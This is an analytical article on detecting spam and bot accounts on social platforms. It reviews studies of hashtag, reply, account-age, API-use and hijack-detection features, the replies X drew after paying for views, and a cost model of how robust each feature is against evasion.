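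TRACE-Bot classified 98.5% of accounts correctly on a collection of the fox8 accounts and an equal number of human accounts. On a second collection, whose bots came from a simulation, it classified 97.5% correctly. Wang, Lin and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Evidence used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on simulated bots |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |
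| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Posting sequence only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Machine-written text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The profile alone did as well as the whole system on fox8 and better on the simulated bots. Removing the text scores from the full system lowered accuracy on fox8 from 98.5% to 98.0%, a difference of two of the 456 test accounts. The text scores alone wrongly flagged about a quarter of the human accounts.

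The profile result may depend on how Yang and Menczer built the fox8 collection. They took the human accounts from four existing collections, with tweets gathered years before ChatGPT's release, to reduce the chance that it had written any of them. Some of the bot accounts were created in 2023, after the human tweets had been gathered, so a classifier could tell those bots from the human accounts by creation date alone. Many of the bots also mentioned cryptocurrency in their descriptions, and a network that promoted something else would not.

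Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show whether an account sends spam. Most people in Yang and Menczer's hand-checked sample had posted text from ChatGPT for harmless reasons, and a spammer can still write a pitch by hand.

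## Hashtags, mentions and replies

Spammers need to reach people who do not follow them, and they can do so through hashtags, mentions and replies. A hashtag is a word or phrase marked with "#", and anyone who looks it up can see the messages that contain it. A mention is another user's name marked with "@", which notifies that user. A reply appears under the message it answers, so people who read that message may also see the reply.

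| Feature | Calculation | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtags per message | Hashtags / messages | The sender |
| Hashtags per word | Hashtags in a message / words in it | The sender |
| Mentions per message | Mentions / messages | The sender |
| Reply share | Messages that answer another message / all messages | The sender |
| Replies received | Number of messages that answer the account's own | Other people |

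Reply status is a yes-or-no feature of a single message. Spammers can change any feature they control by posting differently, but an account receives replies only if somebody answers it.

Hashtag counts depend on how a platform marks topics. According to Dataconomy, Threads dropped the hash symbol from its topic tags, so a feature that counts "#" misses them.

### Crowding into trending topics

Twitter published a list of trending topics, which made it easy for spammers to add popular topics to unrelated tweets. But hashtags per tweet ranked only tenth among the attributes Benevenuto and colleagues used to detect spam. One likely reason is that everyone in their collection had tweeted about a trending topic, so many ordinary users had used hashtags too. A random sample might have shown a wider gap between spammers and ordinary users.

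Antonakaki and colleagues studied the same behaviour on a larger scale, with 150 million tweets on trending topics from early 2014. They identified spam by where its links led, so their labels did not depend on hashtags. The number of different trending topics an account used was the best feature for separating spam accounts from others, and was more useful than its total number of hashtags. They inferred that spammers switched topics to appear in many searches but limited their total hashtags to avoid Twitter's filters. In March 2014, spam tweets used 55% of the trending topics, and three-quarters of those topics appeared in spam on only one day.

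Mentions barely differed between the two groups, and the researchers concluded that spammers were not exploiting them. But the researchers had collected only tweets containing a trending topic, so they would have missed spam that relied on mentions alone.

They also built a classifier for single tweets, aimed at the campaigns that promised people more followers. Its most useful rule, which flagged any tweet with four or more trending topics, caught 79.6% of the campaigns' tweets on its own and wrongly flagged 0.77% of the others. Since about 1% of all tweets belonged to the campaigns, about half of the tweets it flagged came from outside them. The full decision tree, which also used links, hashtags, mentions and retweet status, caught 81% of the campaigns' tweets with a false positive rate of 0.18%, and its precision was about 81%. Some of the tweets counted as false positives were probably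 other spam, because the researchers treated every tweet outside these campaigns as legitimate.

A rule like this misjudges ordinary people because big events produce several trending topics at once. Someone watching a football match might tag the tournament, both teams and a player in one tweet. Measuring hashtags per word can make things worse. Compare two made-up tweets:

- "Goal! #ENG #WorldCup" has two hashtags in three words, or 0.67 per word.
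- "Win a free phone today #WorldCup #NewMusic #Budget #MondayMood" has four in nine words, or 0.44 per word.

The fan looks more suspicious than the spammer by hashtags per word, but less suspicious by hashtags per message. Neither count measures whether the hashtags fit the message, though a human reader can see that the fan's do and the spammer's do not.

A spammer can evade both counts by using one hashtag that fits the text. This reduces the tweet's reach, since it appears under one topic instead of four. Covering all four would take four tweets, which would raise the account's posting volume and, if the tweets are alike, its message similarity.

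### Replying and being answered

In 2010, spammers on Twitter mostly broadcast links and had little reason to converse, while ordinary people used the site partly to talk to friends. In Benevenuto and colleagues' ranking of features, the share of a user's tweets that were replies ranked fifth, and the numbers of replies sent and received ranked sixth and seventh.

The two counts partly measure how long an account has existed and how many people follow it. A legitimate user who joined yesterday has received no replies, and neither have most spam accounts that Twitter suspends within a day. The share of an account's posts that are replies avoids this problem but varies widely among legitimate accounts, from weather services that may never reply to anyone to customer service accounts that may post only replies.

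Spammers can also easily raise their reply share. In the earlier example of dilution, if the 150 harmless messages were all replies, the account would have a reply share of 0.75 as well as a lower URL ratio.

Getting replies is harder, because people have to find the message worth answering. *@GrokSet* (2026) offers some evidence of this. Replies by Grok, the chatbot on X, received 37.5% fewer direct replies and 8.3% fewer likes than human tweets in the same conversation. The comparison is within conversations because any reply under a viral post gets more attention than one in a quiet thread. But the result may not apply to spam accounts that pretend to be human, since users know that Grok is a chatbot.

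Spammers can also have their own accounts reply to one another, as the fox8 accounts that Yang and Menczer studied did. Reading the conversations may not expose them. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to distinguish human discussions from ones written by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, and concluded that language models can generate realistic discussions among several users. The pattern of who replies to whom is better evidence, as it was for fox8.

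Spam can make a raw count of replies misleading. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, spam had flooded 33,578 posts, or 0.8% of the total, and that these posts held about half of all stored comments. Many had suspiciously round totals, such as 505 or 1,005 comments. The researchers identified them with two measures, the share of comments with unique text (below 50%) and the share from unique authors (below 20%). Such a filter works against a few accounts that repeat themselves. A spammer with a language model and many accounts could evade it, but would have to create and maintain those accounts.

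### When the reply is the spam

The reply spammers that Uehara and Murayama studied wanted X's payments for views, so they did not need replies or clicks.

The researchers in the study collected 9,909 replies to 101 Japanese posts, each of which had received more than 50,000 likes within a day. The replies came from 6,278 accounts, but 781 of these had disappeared from X before the researchers could retrieve their profiles. Of the remaining 5,497 accounts, 993 were reply spammers and the rest were general users.

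| | Reply spammers | General users |
|---|---|---|
| Average posts per day | 42.9 | 14.0 |
| Average posts per day, accounts under 500 days old | 87.2 | 13.6 |
| Accounts with more than 10,000 posts | 72% | 41% |

The features from 2010 would not have helped much. Every account in the collection had replied to something, so whether an account had replied could not distinguish the groups. The reply spammers also had the more balanced following-to-follower ratios and rarely posted links.

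Many reply spammers may have been people. Their posting followed regular daily and weekly patterns and peaked at about 15:00 Japanese time, three hours after that of general users. Uehara and Murayama took this as a sign of human involvement. The spammers may have been in South Asia, since 15:00 in Japan is 11:30 in India and phrases such as "cricket lover" and "jay shree" were common in their profiles. Some were probably also selling publicity, because "DM for" was another common phrase, often alongside words like "ads" and "promotions".

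The account labels are the weakest part of the study. The researchers looked for four signs:

- a screen name that did not look Japanese
- a profile written in another language
- the paid verification badge, which an account needs to receive advertising revenue
- replies that ignored the original post or used formulaic language

They do not explain how many signs an account needed. A Brazilian student who pays for X and replies sensibly to a Japanese post would have three of the four signs without sending spam.

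The labels also affect the results. If a foreign-language profile counts towards the spam label, English phrases will be more common in the spammers' profiles. Posting times will differ too, because accounts in other languages often belong to people in other time zones. The gap in posts per day may also be partly due to the badge, since people who pay for X probably use it more. That gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, particularly among newer accounts, but it is unclear from the study how much.

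### Comparing a reply with the post it answers

Uehara and Murayama also built a classifier for individual replies, with labels that did not use the badge or the account's name. Four people, including the researchers, read each reply along with the post it answered. They marked a reply as spam if at least two of them thought it was irrelevant or nonsensical and sounded machine-written. Of the 9,909 replies, 4,360 (44%) were spam. This is much higher than the 18% of accounts labelled as reply spammers, partly because some spammers probably replied to several posts.

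The classifier looks for replies that do not fit the conversation. It uses sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and works in two steps. The researchers first trained the embedding model on 250,000 posts and replies from early 2020, before X began paying for views. Training moved the embedding of each post closer to that of its real reply and further from those of replies to other posts, which stood in for spam. A small neural network then learned to label replies from

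(*p*, *r*, *p* − *r*, *p* × *r*)

where *p* is the embedding of the parent post, *r* is the embedding of the reply, and the subtraction and multiplication work number by number. The last two parts tell the network where the meanings differ and where they agree.

The researchers trained the network on 80% of the replies and tested it on the rest. They compared it with a logistic regression on weighted word counts, with BERT, an older language model that they trained for this task, and with GPT-4.1, which they gave instructions but did not train.

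| Classifier | Accuracy | Spam caught | Precision on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 67% | 60% | 63% |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1, ten examples | 80% | 90% | 71% |
| BERT | 89% | 90% | 85% |
| Embeddings without the 2020 training | 91% | 85% | 93% |
| Embeddings with the 2020 training | 92% | 88% | 93% |

Training on older conversations raised accuracy by only one percentage point, or about 20 of nearly 2,000 replies. All the other classifiers also saw the parent post, so the experiment does not show how much comparing a reply with its parent post helped. The network may have learned mostly from the wording of the replies. The random split put replies to the same 101 posts, and probably replies by the same spammers, in both the training and test sets, so accuracy on new posts could be lower.

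The classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of legitimate replies. That error rate is tolerable under very popular posts, where nearly half the replies were spam. But if only 1% of replies were spam, as may be the case under an ordinary post, precision would fall from 93% to about 15%.

Many of the spam replies the classifier missed were exact copies of the parent post. For a copy, *r* equals *p*, so *p* − *r* is zero and the reply looks perfectly relevant. An exact-match check would catch these. The classifier also tended to flag short but sensible replies as spam, perhaps because they resembled formulaic spam. It could not judge replies to images because it read only text.

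Fluent replies are a bigger problem, because a language model can write one that is relevant to the parent post, which removes the mismatch the classifier detects. The readers in this study would probably have labelled such replies as legitimate, so the 92% would not count them as misses.

Machine-written replies may still be detectable from their writing. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) had nine language models write one-sentence replies to real social media posts in the style of particular users. The replies differed from human ones, especially in emotion and style. Most of the models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, so replies from larger ones may be harder to detect. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) pairs real posts on X with machine-written ones and notes that a single machine-written text may look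 plausible, but analysis of many reveals consistent patterns. If so, a classifier would need an account's history to find them.

### Platforms change the rules for replies

By 2026, X was also restricting how accounts could reply and how they could earn money from replies. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) reported that X cut off apps that rewarded people for posting on 15 January. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed these apps for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". Cryptocurrency projects had been giving tokens to people who posted about them, according to Social Media Today.

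The next change, on 23 February, effectively turned a spam-detection feature into a rule for apps. An app can now reply to a post through X's programming interface only if the post's author mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts, according to *変更履歴*, X's Japanese developer changelog. Customers on the Enterprise plan are exempt. X's *Developer Guidelines* also require prior approval for apps that post AI-written replies, and prohibit apps from posting to trending topics to gain visibility.

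Whether somebody invited a reply is a better feature for detecting spam than whether the message is a reply. A customer service account and a reply spammer can both post almost only replies, but customers contact the customer service account first. An invitation also has to come from another account, so a spammer cannot create one just by posting more.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that developers had previously used scripts to send generic replies to popular posts instantly. The new rule blocks this method, but it does not apply to replies that people type themselves, and it did not end automated replies. In July, X removed 42,000 more accounts that were using chatbots to reply. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026) reported that, according to Bier, most of them posted about artificial intelligence to build an audience and attract paid promotions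 from AI companies. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each one. Some spammers had used Grok to write their replies. Bier said X now takes 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method, but nobody outside the company has checked these figures.

X has also tried to make this spam less profitable. Hutchinson reported in *X updates its engagement bait detection* (2026) that X had begun using Grok to find accounts that ask for engagement and remove them from its revenue-sharing programme. X can do this without proving that an account is automated, and a wrongly flagged user loses payments rather than the account.

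YouTube's new tools let channel managers group similar comments and review, answer or delete them together, according to *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering* (Hutchinson, 2026). Grouping saves time when spammers repeat themselves, but fans also post similar comments, so managers still have to decide which groups are spam.

Stricter enforcement against automated replies has also affected people who post a lot. In May, PiunikaWeb (2026) described complaints from users whom X had blocked for automated activity. One said this seemed to happen to very active accounts. X flagged another user for spam in July and restored the account about 12 hours after the user asked for a review. By October, X was requiring flagged accounts to pass a test showing that a real person was using them, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). A person who sends spam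 by hand could pass this test.

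## Account age, posting volume and signs of automation

An account's age, how much it has posted and whether software did the posting help a platform decide whether to ask for proof that a person runs it. Most of these features can be checked from the public profile alone. The two accounts in this table are made up.

| Feature | Calculation | Honest newcomer | Spam account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Days since the account opened | 2 | 60 |
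| Total messages | All messages since then | 6 | 60 |
| Messages per day | Total messages / account age | 3 | 1 |
| Follows per day | Accounts followed / account age | 20 | 8 |
| Profile completeness | Picture, description and link filled in | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Handle pattern | Digits in the username | 5 | 0 |
| Interface ratio | Messages sent through the programming interface / all messages | 0 | 0.9 |

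A programming interface lets software post without using the website or app. In the table, the spam account looks more suspicious than the newcomer only on the interface ratio.

### Testing age on newcomers

When a platform suspends a spam account, the spammer has to open a new one, whose age starts at zero. Honest users may keep one account for years, so spam accounts are younger on average. Account age tied for first by information gain among Yang and colleagues' 18 features, but ranked seventh by AUC and eighth by chi-squared.

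Honest users have new accounts too, which limits how well account age identifies spammers. *Twitter Newcomers* (Cola, Mazza and Tesconi, 2023) tracked 510,841 accounts opened in the second half of April 2020, which the researchers found on average 16 seconds after creation. They could do this because each Twitter account's identification number includes its creation time to the millisecond, which let them guess the numbers of accounts that had just opened. Within 21 days, Twitter had suspended 24.5% of the accounts, and users had closed another 4.3%. A rule that flagged every account under three weeks old would have flagged about three accounts that Twitter did not suspend for each one that it did.

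Old age is stronger evidence that an account is legitimate than newness is that it is spam. Twitter suspended about 142,000 of these accounts over two years, and 88% of the suspensions came in the first 21 days. Twitter later suspended fewer than 5% of the accounts still open at that point. Some of this pattern may reflect Twitter's methods. If Twitter treated new accounts as suspicious, a classifier trained with suspensions as labels would partly learn Twitter's policy.

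It is unclear how many of the surviving accounts were honest. Cola and colleagues classed only 3.8% of the original accounts as active and probably genuine after two years, counting those with at least 20 tweets and a low score from Botometer, a classifier that estimates whether software runs an account. This figure is probably too low because it excludes honest users who join only to read, and 52% of the newcomers neither posted nor liked anything in their first three weeks.

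New users can also look like spammers when measured by follows per day. Yang and colleagues estimated this rate by dividing the number of accounts followed by the account's age. In the longest-lasting campaign that Stringhini and colleagues studied, spam accounts followed about nine people a day. Someone who follows 40 accounts while signing up has a rate of 40 on the first day, and Twitter encouraged this by suggesting accounts during registration.

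### Empty profiles and odd usernames

Almaatouq, Shmueli and colleagues (2016) collected 114 million tweets from 30 million accounts in March and April 2013 for *If It Looks Like a Spammer and Behaves Like a Spammer*. They counted an account as spam if Twitter had suspended it or it no longer existed, which was true of 7% of the accounts. They then used a clustering method to split the spam accounts into two groups.

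| | Default settings | Default picture | Link in profile | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other accounts | 22% | 1.3% | 29% | 84% |
| Less active spam accounts | 76% | 14% | 4% | 60% |
| More active spam accounts | 36% | 1.5% | 20% | 85% |

Default profile pictures were about eleven times as common among the less active spam accounts as among other accounts, but they are weak evidence of spam. If 1% of all accounts belonged to that group, a rule that flagged default pictures would catch only 14% of the group, and only about 10% of the accounts it flagged would belong to it. The more active spam accounts looked nearly the same as other accounts. Spammers can also fill in a profile with little work, as the fox8 bots did with stolen selfies.

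A username with many digits may come from software that generates names in bulk, but honest newcomers may also add digits because the name they want is taken. Stringhini and colleagues had to add a random number to each first and last name for this reason when they named their Twitter honeypots. Usernames are more useful for comparing accounts. Washha, Mezghani and Sèdes write in *Behavioural account-based features for filtering out social spammers* that spammers often open a campaign's accounts within a day or so. Fifty accounts that opened on one day with usernames in the same format are much stronger evidence than one odd username.

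### Why volume points both ways

Most of the spam accounts that Stringhini and colleagues found sent fewer than 20 messages, which they thought was because heavy posting would attract the platform's attention. They assumed that an account with hundreds of messages was unlikely to be spam. This fits the less active group of spam accounts in Almaatouq and colleagues' study, half of which had posted fewer than 29 tweets. But the median in the more active group was around 2,000, about the same as for ordinary users.

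Almaatouq and colleagues suggested that the more active group consisted mainly of compromised accounts. A simpler explanation for at least part of the group may be that they counted as spam any account that no longer existed, including some that belonged to ordinary people who had left Twitter.

The reply spammers that Uehara and Murayama studied posted three times as often as general users. This differs from 2010, probably because reply spammers earn money in a different way. A spammer who needed clicks on a link could discard an account after a day. Reply spammers need to keep the account that X pays, and each extra reply may earn them more.

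An account can also have a low message total but a high daily rate, for example if it sends 15 messages on its only day. A random forest can learn that both very low and very high volume are suspicious, but only if its training data contains both kinds of spam account. A forest trained on Stringhini and colleagues' spam accounts would probably treat a reply spammer's thousands of posts as a sign of legitimacy.

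Spammers can change how much they post at will. Yang and colleagues found that the spam accounts missed by earlier classifiers had posted many more tweets than spam accounts in general, and took this as evidence of evasion. This evidence is weak for the same reason as their evidence on follower counts.

### Timing and the programming interface

Software can post at hours when most people are asleep. Stringhini and colleagues saw some bots become more active around midnight, Pacific time, when legitimate activity was at its lowest. Using posting hours to detect bots works only if the classifier knows the user's time zone, and it would make night workers look suspicious.

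The regularity of posting does not depend on time zones. Amleshwaram (2012), in *Spammer Detection on Online Social Networks*, used the variance of the gaps between an account's tweets:

variance = Σ (gap − average gap)² / number of gaps

An account that posts every ten minutes has a variance of 0 in the gaps between its posts. A person whose gaps are 5, 20 and 95 minutes has an average gap of 40 minutes and a variance of 1,550. But a weather service that posts every hour also has a variance of 0, and a spammer can raise the variance by adding random delays. Amleshwaram therefore also measured how many different apps an account posted from and how much its number of tweets varied from one hour to the next, which helps to identify accounts that post in bursts.

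With these and other features, his classifier caught 96% of the spam accounts. He gives the false positive rate as 0.01% in one place and 0.8% in another. The lower figure may come from rounding 0.008 to 0.01 and then adding a percent sign by mistake. The test was also easy in one respect, because he took his legitimate examples from accounts that verified users followed, which would include few ordinary newcomers.

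Yang and colleagues designed their automation features to catch spammers who dilute their links with harmless messages. Twitter labelled each tweet with the app that sent it, or with "API" if the app's maker had not registered it. The researchers calculated three features from this label. The interface ratio is the share of an account's tweets labelled "API", and the other two features are the share of those tweets that contain a link and how similar those tweets are to one another. The table uses the earlier example of an account that posted 50 links and then added 150 harmless messages.

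| How the account posts | URL ratio | Interface ratio | Links among interface messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only, through the interface | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links through the interface, harmless messages through the website | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Everything through the interface | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Everything through the website | 0.25 | 0 | Undefined |

Adding messages without links always lowers the URL ratio, but at least one interface feature stays at 1 unless the spammer stops sending the links through the programming interface. In 2010, when Yang and colleagues collected their data, posting large numbers of messages through the website was much more work than using the interface. The interface ratio ranked first by information gain and chi-squared, and third by AUC. The share of interface messages with links ranked between second and fifth, and similarity among interface messages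 ranked no higher than 13th.

These features depend on spammers using a channel that the platform labels and ordinary people avoid. On Facebook, 80% of the bots that Stringhini and colleagues detected sent their spam through the mobile site, which was simpler to automate and did not make users solve a puzzle before sending a friend request, so an interface ratio would have missed them. A spammer on Twitter could also use a registered app, and the label would then show that app's name.

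X's February 2026 rule against uninvited replies through its API also pushes reply spammers away from it. They can type by hand or have software operate an ordinary browser, and either way the posts appear to come from the website. Customer service tools and weather accounts still use the API, so posting mostly through it could become a sign of legitimacy. Platforms can look for other traces, such as the location of a user's IP address, but outside researchers cannot see these.

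### When a badge changes its meaning

Twitter originally used its blue badge to confirm the identity of well-known people and brands. Almaatouq and colleagues used the badge as a feature, and Amleshwaram relied on it to choose legitimate accounts. Both decisions were reasonable while spammers could not easily get a badge.

Twitter began selling its verification badge in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. The European Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, including €45 million for the badge, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The Commission found that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Polish regulator UKE noted in *European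 Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the law does not require platforms to verify users but does prohibit misleading people about verification.

The sale of verification badges would also mislead a classifier trained on data from before November 2022. The classifier would treat the badge as strong evidence that an account is legitimate, but reply spammers now need it to collect payments from X. Retraining could correct this, but the badge would probably remain a weak feature because many ordinary people also pay for it. Uehara and Murayama's data cannot show how much more common the badge is among spammers, because they used it to help decide which accounts were spam.

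### Old accounts and stolen accounts

A spammer cannot change an account's creation date, but can buy an old account. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, by Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, describes an underground market in Twitter accounts, though Yang and colleagues considered old accounts expensive enough to rate account age as a highly robust feature. Spammers could also open accounts and leave them idle until they age. Of the accounts that Cola and colleagues tracked, 53% were still open after two years with fewer than 20 tweets. Most were probably abandoned, but an account that a spammer was saving for later would look the same.

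Spammers can instead take over a real person's account. Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Consequences of Connectivity*, identified 14 million hijacked Twitter accounts between January and October 2013, compared with nearly five million fake ones that sent spam. They told the two apart by what happened afterwards, since owners usually deleted the spam when they got their accounts back, whereas Twitter suspended the fakes. The median takeover lasted one day, and 21% of the victims never returned to Twitter. The count leaves out small attacks because the researchers discarded any group of similar tweets with fewer than 2,000 users.

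Classifiers that look at an account's whole history miss nearly all takeovers. In *COMPA*, Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2013) built a classifier based on Stringhini's 2010 design and ran it on 94,272 accounts that their own system had flagged as compromised. It marked 152 (0.16%) as spam. A few spam messages barely change the averages of an account with years of ordinary ones.

### How COMPA detects a takeover

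COMPA compares each new message with the same account's earlier ones. It uses seven features:

- the hour of day
- the app that sent the message
- the language
- the topic, as shown by hashtags
- the websites linked to
- the people addressed
- whether those people belong to the sender's local network, where the platform records this

Each feature gives a score from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly unusual). Suppose a user has written 12 messages in English and nine in German, an average of 10.5 per language. A new message in English scores 0 because the English count is above the average. A message in Russian scores 1 because the user has never used that language. The German count is below the average, so a message in German scores 1 minus German's share of the 21 messages (1 − 9/21, or about 0.57).

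Links are scored differently because many messages have none. When an account links to a website for the first time, the link's score is the share of the account's past messages that had no link. The link is therefore rated very unusual for someone who rarely posts links and unremarkable for someone who posts them constantly.

COMPA takes a weighted sum of the scores. On Twitter, the app used to post had by far the largest weight, at 3.3, followed by the people addressed at 1.4 and the websites linked to at 0.96. Twitter attached the app's name automatically, so a hijacker who sent spam with different software could not easily hide the change.

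People get new phones and travel, so a break from habit is not enough to flag an account. Egele and colleagues tested a recent tweet from each of 64,368 randomly chosen users. About 3.4% of the tweets broke the user's pattern without coming from a popular app that posts automatically, and the researchers found no sign of an attack in any of these. At 150 million tweets a day, roughly Twitter's volume in 2011, that rate would produce about five million false alarms daily.

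COMPA therefore looks for groups of at least ten messages, sent within an hour, that share four words in a row or a link. It flags a group if enough of its *n* messages break their senders' patterns:

required share = max(0.1, 0.82 − 0.005*n*)

COMPA treats every account in a group as compromised if enough of the group's messages depart from their senders' usual behavior. The threshold is 77% for a group of ten, 32% for a group of 100, and 10% for groups of 144 or more.

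Egele and colleagues ran the system on 1.4 billion tweets from May to August 2011 and reported 383,613 compromised accounts. They got this figure by adding the accounts found through shared words to those found through shared links, then subtracting the estimated mistakes. Accounts found both ways seem to be counted twice, so the number of different accounts was probably lower. Of the 343,229 accounts found through shared words, 3.6% were wrongly flagged.

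Later checks of the messages and accounts support this result. Three months later, only 24% of the suspicious messages were still online, compared with 82% of a sample from groups that COMPA had judged harmless. Yet 96% of the flagged accounts still existed, and Twitter had suspended only 0.6%. This is consistent with owners recovering their accounts and deleting the spam. It also counts against Almaatouq and colleagues' suggestion that most accounts in their more active group were compromised, because that group included only accounts that had been suspended or no longer existed.

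The detection rate is less certain. Because of Twitter's data limits, COMPA could check only the largest groups each hour, and it ignores accounts with fewer than ten messages. It also cannot flag a hijacker who sends a single message from one account. In July 2011, someone took over a Fox News account and falsely reported that President Obama had been assassinated. The tweets differed from the account's usual pattern on every feature except language, but there were too few similar messages for COMPA to form a group.

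*Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) adapted COMPA to detect single takeovers of popular accounts. One test case was the hijacked Associated Press account that falsely reported an explosion at the White House in 2013. The tweet stood out because the hijacker had posted it directly through Twitter and without a link, according to Pacific Standard's *Defending Social Media in Real Time*. The same year, the restaurant chain Chipotle staged a fake hack of its own account. COMPA correctly found no takeover because the tweets matched the account's normal behaviour, The Daily Dot reported.

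Thomas and colleagues chose not to model each account's past behaviour when they looked for hijacked accounts. They thought that keeping a history for every user would take too many resources at scale, and noted that behaviour also changes when people travel or install new apps. They instead relied on deletions and suspensions, which they checked at least a month after the tweets, so in that form the method could count hijacked accounts but was too late to protect their owners.

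Egele and colleagues argued that writing a different message to suit each victim would take hijackers too much effort. Language models can now write such messages easily, and messages that share no words or links would not form a group. The hijacker would still need to read each victim's history, and a new app or an unfamiliar website could reveal the takeover.

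## What makes a feature hard to evade

A feature can separate spam accounts from legitimate ones very well and still be cheap to fake. In Yang and colleagues' data, the following-to-follower ratio tied for first of 18 features by information gain, but spammers could improve theirs by buying followers for a few cents each. Yang and colleagues warned against confusing a feature's rank with its robustness, which is how much it costs a spammer to make the feature look legitimate.

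A feature's rank depends on how spammers behaved when the researchers collected the data. The rank can fall once classifiers start to use the feature, because spammers have the most reason to fake the features that give them away. Yang and colleagues considered a feature robust if evading it forces spammers to change how they work, or takes a lot of money, time or other resources.

### Cost minus profit

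They defined the robustness of a feature *F* as

*R*(*F*) = *C*(*F*) − *P*(*F*)

where *C*(*F*) is the cost of evading the feature and *P*(*F*) is the profit the spammer makes from the spam. If *R* is negative, evasion pays.

For the following-to-follower ratio, suppose a classifier flags accounts with a ratio above *T*. A spammer who wants to follow *N* accounts needs *N*/*T* followers, so

*R* = (*N*/*T*) × *c* − *N* × *p*

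where *c* is the price of a follower and *p* is the profit from each account followed. With 2,000 accounts to follow, a threshold of 2 and followers at 2 cents each, the spammer needs 1,000 followers, which cost $20. Yang and colleagues found prices between 0.49 and 4.9 cents on eight websites, so the same followers could have cost anywhere from $4.90 to $49.

*N* appears in both terms, so it does not affect whether evasion is profitable. Evasion is profitable if *p* is larger than *c*/*T*, which is one cent in this example. Lowering the threshold *T* to 1 would double *c*/*T* to two cents.

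Yang and colleagues assumed that *p* was much larger than the price of a follower, but did not measure *p*. A rough calculation suggests that their assumption did not always hold. If a spam account has 100 real followers and sends 20 links, the links reach people about 2,000 times. At the 0.13% clickthrough rate measured in *@spam*, that brings two or three visits, so $20 spent on followers comes to almost $8 per visit. Buying followers makes more sense for an account that will send hundreds of links.

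The formula for the URL ratio has the same form:

*R* = (*m*/*T*) × *c*ₜ − *m* × *p*ₜ

where *m* is the number of spam messages with links, *c*ₜ is the cost of posting one message and *p*ₜ is the profit from one spam message. Software makes each post almost free, so the total cost stays low even at a threshold as strict as 0.1.

The interface ratio is harder to evade because the harmless messages have to come from the website. An account that sends 50 messages through the programming interface needs 450 website posts to bring the ratio down to 0.1, so a spammer with 100 such accounts needs 45,000. Software that operates the website would make these posts much easier to produce.

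### Grades for 25 features

Yang and colleagues used this reasoning to grade features as low, medium or high in robustness.

| Type of feature | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Followers; accounts followed; total tweets | Following-to-follower ratio; reputation | Account age |
| Content | URL ratio; share of distinct links; hashtags; replies or retweets; message similarity; duplicate count; spam words | | |
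| Position in the network | Number of mutual follows | Follow-back share | Clustering coefficient; betweenness |
| Accounts followed | Their average follower count; their average number of tweets | | *M* (accounts followed / their median follower count) |
| Timing | Follows per day; tweets per day | | |
| Automation | | Interface ratio; links among interface messages; similarity of interface messages | |

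Their table grades 15 features low, six medium and four high, for a total of 25, but their text gives the counts as 16, four and four, for a total of 24. Yang and colleagues' earlier version had 24 features, graded 14, six and four. Moving the following-to-follower ratio and reputation from medium to low in that version would give the later text's counts. Their argument also supports a low grade for the ratio, since they write that a spammer can evade it by "spending little money".

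The grades are also not strictly comparable, because Yang and colleagues left out the profit term for mutual follows and the follow-back share and considered only the cost. They took the average follow-back share on Twitter as 22.1%, so a spam account that follows 2,000 others would need 442 follow-backs to look average. That many are hard to get by following strangers at random, but much easier to get by targeting people who habitually follow back.

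The two features that best separated the two groups, as measured by AUC, were link features with low robustness grades. The four features with high grades ranked between sixth and 17th. A classifier that used only those four would therefore leave out much of the evidence that worked best at the time.

### What followers and accounts cost

Yang and colleagues called their model a first attempt and listed factors they could not measure, including the cost to a spammer of losing a working account. Later studies of the market for accounts provide some evidence about that cost.

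Thomas and colleagues studied the market for Twitter accounts by monitoring 27 sellers, who typically charged $40 per 1,000 accounts, according to an article from the RCMP, Canada's federal police. MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013) reported that the researchers bought 121,027 accounts for just over $5,000. In the months when these sellers were active, they registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

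At that price, the $20 needed to disguise one account's ratio would buy 500 new accounts. Replacing an account is therefore often cheaper than disguising it, which may be why so many spammers let Twitter suspend their accounts within a day. Disguising an account is worth the money only if the account has something a new one lacks, such as real followers or a right to payments.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) has the newest data on the price of getting a fake account through phone verification. Many platforms text new users a code to confirm that their phone number works. Sellers keep thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers to receive these codes for their customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

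| What the money buys | Price | Period |
|---|---|---|
| One Twitter follower | 0.49 to 4.9 cents | 2011 or earlier |
| One Twitter account, in bulk | About 4 cents | 2012–2013 |
| One verification for Facebook's owner, Meta | 8 cents | 2024–2025 |
| One verification for X or Instagram | 10 cents | 2024–2025 |
| One verification for Telegram | 89 cents | 2024–2025 |
| One verification for WhatsApp | $1.02 | 2024–2025 |

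The recent figures are worldwide averages from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). They cover only verification, whereas the 2013 price was for a finished account, so they cannot be compared to find how much account prices have risen.

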